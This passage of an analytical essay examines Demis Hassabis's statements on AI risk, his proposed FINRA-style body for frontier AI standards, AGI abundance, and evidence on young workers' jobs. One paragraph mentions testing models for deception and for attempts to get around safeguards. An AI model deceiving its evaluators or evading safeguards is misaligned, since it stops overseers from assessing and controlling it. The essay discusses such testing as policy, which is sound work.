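Two months after the letter, he did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Mallaby he would have liked a second sentence about AI's benefits.

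By the 2025 Hard Fork interview, he hoped AGI would take longer, so that countries had time to cooperate "at least on a scientific level". When the hosts asked whether the United States was heading for a conflict with China over AI, he said he thought AI was getting caught up in larger geopolitical shifts, and he hoped more powerful systems would make countries realise "we're all in this together". He saw both sides of the debate over export controls. He doubted it was a good idea for many places to be able to train frontier models, but he also wanted the world to adopt Western technology.

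In Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for the world but would need coordination, and that countries should agree on minimum safety standards for deployment. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's longer timelines to his own, but that American companies can't slow down while China builds the same technology at a similar pace. He said the United States should therefore stop selling China advanced chips, which he compared to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The race would then be between "me and Demis", he said, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

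The two men agree about the goal, and Amodei at least names a policy that might make it possible. It would work only if chip controls held China back by more than the time the laboratories wanted to spend. A month earlier, according to TeamDay, Hassabis had put China "months, not years" behind, and a lead that short would give the laboratories little time. At the end of the session, Hassabis said that slower progress would be better for the world, and the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of the Economist, told both men that they could do something about that.

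Hassabis has also argued that the market rewards caution, because businesses want guarantees and won't buy from a company whose model misbehaves. That should help prevent failures that hurt the customer, but it does much less to prevent a model from harming other people while serving its customer well.

### A standards body, and a warning about regulation

In May 2025 Hassabis told the hosts that there were no agreed benchmarks for safety and reliability, and that industry and academics should be working on them. McDowell reports that a year later, at Stanford, he asked for "smart regulation" that is "fleet-footed" and worried about a "race to the bottom" among laboratories. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) also quotes him as saying that humanity has "little margin for error" over the next decade.

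Hassabis set out a detailed plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to create a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

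The body would set benchmarks, and any model that exceeded certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from and whether it was open or closed. At first, laboratories would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Examiners would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write their own secret tests so that laboratories could not train for them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

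The slowdown clause partly meets his objections to the 2023 letter, since it gives the few leading developers a common supervisor, but it does not cover China. In Paris he said that rules must be international, and he now hopes that an American system will lead other countries to agree on shared standards. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year and that the administration's response had been "very positive". Amodei has called for a stronger agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

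The plan has two large gaps. The review takes place before release, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally for months without submitting it, which was the concern about AlphaEvolve. Control over the American market also does little to limit open models from abroad, which anyone can download. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities and be beyond any government's control.

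In October he sounded much less keen on regulation. According to 程, he told the Wall Street Journal that it is completely wrong to regulate something people don't yet fully understand, because the result will almost certainly be bad regulation, which does more harm than none. 澎湃新闻 reports the same argument from the interview. Both reports are in Chinese, so his original wording may have been milder. Mallaby had taken nearly the opposite view a month earlier in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), where he said "the sooner, the better" about regulation.

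Hassabis's October remark is consistent with his July plan if he was objecting to detailed laws that legislators can't easily revise. His standards body would start with voluntary tests and make them compulsory only after they had worked. But he used our lack of understanding as a reason to hold back in October, and as a reason for urgent action in July, when he said progress was "outpacing our understanding". To know that bad regulation is worse than none, he would also need some idea of how dangerous it is to have none, which depends partly on the probability he won't estimate.

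## Abundance after AGI and who would share in it

Although Hassabis worries about AGI, McDowell records him saying at Stanford in May 2026 that he would be much more worried about climate, energy and disease if he didn't think something like AI was coming. On Hard Fork a year earlier, he used the term "radical abundance" for what he hopes AGI will bring, a society in which AI-driven advances in energy, materials and medicine have left "a lot of resources to go around".

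### From AGI to abundance

The idea is that AGI would speed up science, which would then yield cheap energy, new materials and cures, and that these would make resources plentiful. Society would then have to decide through politics how to share them fairly.

Hassabis argues mainly for the first claim, citing AlphaFold as evidence. He said at Stanford that fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures. AlphaFold could predict one in seconds, so DeepMind ran it on about 200 million proteins and put the results online for free. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, pointed out there that protein folding had come with data and a clear objective. Fusion is harder to approach this way because there is no comparable database of working reactors.

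AlphaFold is not an AGI. Hassabis told Levin he would have preferred to build AGI in a research institute like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps ten years later. In the meantime, he said, researchers could have built specialised systems to cure diseases, so society would not have had to wait for the benefits. If he is right, part of the abundance doesn't depend on AGI, and slowing down would delay fewer benefits than his enthusiasm for AGI suggests.

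He mostly assumes the second and third claims. A fusion breakthrough would make energy cheap only after someone had found sites and capital and built the power stations. Some things, such as houses in central London, would stay scarce however much energy there was. Computing power may be another, since he says even Google doesn't have enough. At Stanford, his answer to scarcity was that people could go into space and use the resources of the whole solar system.

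Hassabis has moved his forecast for all this later, even as he has moved his forecast for AGI earlier. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes his forecast to WIRED that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030, if everything went well. *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. The two forecasts are compatible if the first is about the start of the process. But if AGI arrives around 2030 and the golden era between 2036 and 2041, people will have to live through a gap of six to eleven years.

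Hassabis raised the problem of that transition himself on Hard Fork but didn't offer a solution. He asked what to do in the interim, and said the answer depended partly on how long it lasted. He had heard of a "universal high income" for the period afterward, which he thought would probably be "good and necessary" but complicated. The phrase suggests a regular payment to everyone, large enough to live on comfortably. He didn't say how large the payment would be or who would pay for it.

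### The other 74 people

The hosts asked whether AI was already taking entry-level jobs from graduates. Hassabis said he hadn't seen any studies on this and didn't think there were hard numbers yet. He expected the next five to ten years to follow the usual pattern for a big new technology, in which some jobs disappear and more valuable, usually more interesting ones appear.

One of the hosts (probably Roose, whose Times column on AI and recent graduates came out a week later) had spoken to someone whose previous company had 75 people doing data science and whose new startup had one person doing the same work. The host asked what the other 74 were supposed to do. Hassabis said they could be creating startups, because AI tools let people build things much faster and let designers make software without being programmers. He said there might be fewer big teams and more small ones. He added that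 Google DeepMind had no plan to hire fewer engineers the next year, though this depended on how fast coding agents improved.

The anecdote compares two different companies, and the startup may have had less to do. But if one person can replace 75, the economy would need 75 times as much data science to keep them all in that field. Lower prices increase demand, though rarely by that much, so most of the 74 would have to do something else. Starting a company with AI's help is risky. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones earned lower revenues and profits than those without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business.

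Hassabis's appeal to history also fits poorly with his own forecast in May 2025 that AGI would most likely arrive in the same five to ten years. Earlier technologies left people plenty of work that machines couldn't do, whereas an AGI, as he defines it, could also do the cognitive part of any new job. He told the hosts that things might be different after AGI, and in Davos he called that period "uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum. Yet at Stanford he predicted that AI would make young people far more capable for at least the next ten years, although he expected AGI in about four.

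*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers, to compare how employment has changed since the release of ChatGPT in occupations more and less exposed to AI, by age group. The August 2026 revision, published three months after the podcast, extends the data to June 2026 and finds no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

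That figure is relative, and about half of it comes from growth in less exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI complements the worker.

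The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, which looks like a generally weaker job market. Unemployment among new graduates, however, reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

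So far, Hassabis has been right about the economy as a whole and least convincing about graduates, the group the hosts asked about. He advises students to learn mathematics, science and coding, to master the latest AI tools, and to practise adapting. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on practice. Hassabis's advice can't help students much if companies stop offering the junior jobs where people get that practice.

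### What people will still want from people

In 2025 the hosts asked Hassabis which part of the economy AGI would transform last. He answered that it would be work involving emotion and human contact. He gave WIRED the example of nursing, because patients want empathy from a person. One of the Hard Fork hosts expected heavily regulated fields such as healthcare and education to change last, because of resistance to replacing workers, and Hassabis agreed that they might. The host also asked about people who already use chatbots in place of a therapist charging $100 an hour. Hassabis doubted that this was affecting the real economy much, and said AI couldn't yet do therapy properly.

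His best example is chess, which he once expected to be his career. He played for England's junior teams and was a student at Cambridge when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Computers are now far stronger than any human player, yet people still enjoy chess, just as they celebrate Usain Bolt even though cars are faster. He thinks an AI may one day write a technically good novel, but that it wouldn't have the same "soul" for a reader who knew an AI had written it. Van Gogh's paintings move him partly because he knows what the painter went through, and he would react with "so what" if an AI imitated the brushstrokes.

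These claims are about audiences, so they don't conflict with his view that an AGI must have Mozart's abilities. They do depend on the audience knowing who made the work. They also don't imply that there will be many jobs, because very few people make a living from chess or sprinting, and nobody minds whether a person wrote the payroll software. Chess after Deep Blue is a good answer to the fear that life will lose its point, but it does little to address the loss of income.

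One of the hosts recalled that Henry David Thoreau had retreated to Walden Pond during the Industrial Revolution, and asked whether people would reject AI in the same way. Hassabis thought many would want to get back to nature, and that radical abundance would give them the time, space and resources to do it. Only people with a share of that abundance could afford to, however. Hassabis also thought AGI might lead to a revival of faith, and wanted more philosophers and theologians to work on what AGI means for people.

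### Sharing the gains

The first interview had a segment of more than seven minutes on whether AI would concentrate power, almost as long as the one on Google's new models. In Shortform's paraphrase, Hassabis thought AI could centralise power and wealth if its benefits weren't shared evenly. One of the hosts mentioned that OpenAI had set itself up as a nonprofit. Its founders had started it because they feared such a concentration of power at Google. But a company's legal form doesn't change what AGI costs to build, and TIME noted in 2025 that only a few tech giants had the necessary computing power.

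At Stanford, Hassabis said it would obviously be wrong for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit. His examples of sharing came from his own organisations. About three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold, and DeepMind worked with a Swiss nonprofit that develops drugs for neglected diseases. He hopes Isomorphic Labs can cut the cost of finding a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. The company could then earn money from drugs for diseases of rich countries and cure other diseases without needing a financial return.

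Both examples depend on the owner's generosity. Hassabis praised Google's executives for agreeing to give AlphaFold's predictions away, and said not every company would have done so. Letting one more person use a database also costs almost nothing, whereas energy and computing power that go to one person are not available to another.

The main objection to Hassabis's optimism is that abundance does not guarantee that people will share it fairly. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. Hassabis replied at Stanford that AGI would, for the first time in human existence, create a "non-zero sum world", in which one person's gain need not be another's loss. He said the economic systems tried so far all assumed scarcity, so this world would need a new system.

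His history is wrong, because trade and industry have been making both sides richer for centuries. Growth also doesn't settle how output is shared. If output rises tenfold and the owners of AI keep the whole increase, everyone else is no better or worse off. He would do better to argue that growth makes sharing cheaper. An income guarantee that costs 20 percent of output today would cost 2 percent in an economy ten times as large. The owners might still refuse to pay it, and people whose labour nobody needs couldn't pressure them by striking. The concentration of power is therefore the more serious problem, since it could prevent a fair distribution even when one is easily affordable.

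Hassabis said he was always a little astounded by economists who ask where AI is in the GDP figures when they should be planning for something ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution. He and Levin agreed that the world needs another John Maynard Keynes, the British economist who wrote an essay during the Depression about the economic lives of his generation's grandchildren. Keynes predicted that living standards would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people would work about fifteen hours a week. The first prediction has roughly come true in rich countries, but the second has not. In his July 2026 essay, which Reece (2026) quotes, Hassabis was still asking "what sorts of new economic models" would help everyone thrive after scarcity.

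### Public hostility and the results so far

In 2024 Hassabis told the hosts that the AI field needed to win over the public with clearly beneficial uses. A year later one host said that even more people were now hostile to AI, perhaps because the big laboratories kept telling them that it would eventually replace their jobs. Hassabis replied that the benefits take time to develop, and suggested that a digital assistant that really worked for its owner might change minds.

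At Stanford he said the public was "right to be concerned". He also criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain", and thought people might suspect them of ulterior motives such as raising money. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to him, since he had told WIRED that the colonisation of the galaxy would begin in 2030. He pointed out that AI is hugely popular with young people in India, who see it as an opportunity.

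His remedy hasn't changed. He said there should be "20 AlphaFolds", and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer". A cure would surely improve AI's reputation, but people who welcomed it could still object to losing their jobs.

The cure is also taking longer than he expected. According to Shortform's summary, he predicted in February 2024 that AI-designed drugs would soon enter clinical trials. Two years later, Lichtenberg reported that Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing and the company hoped to start clinical trials by the end of 2026. Hassabis believes computer simulation can make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. It can't do the same for clinical trials, because doctors still have to give the drug to patients and wait to see its effects.
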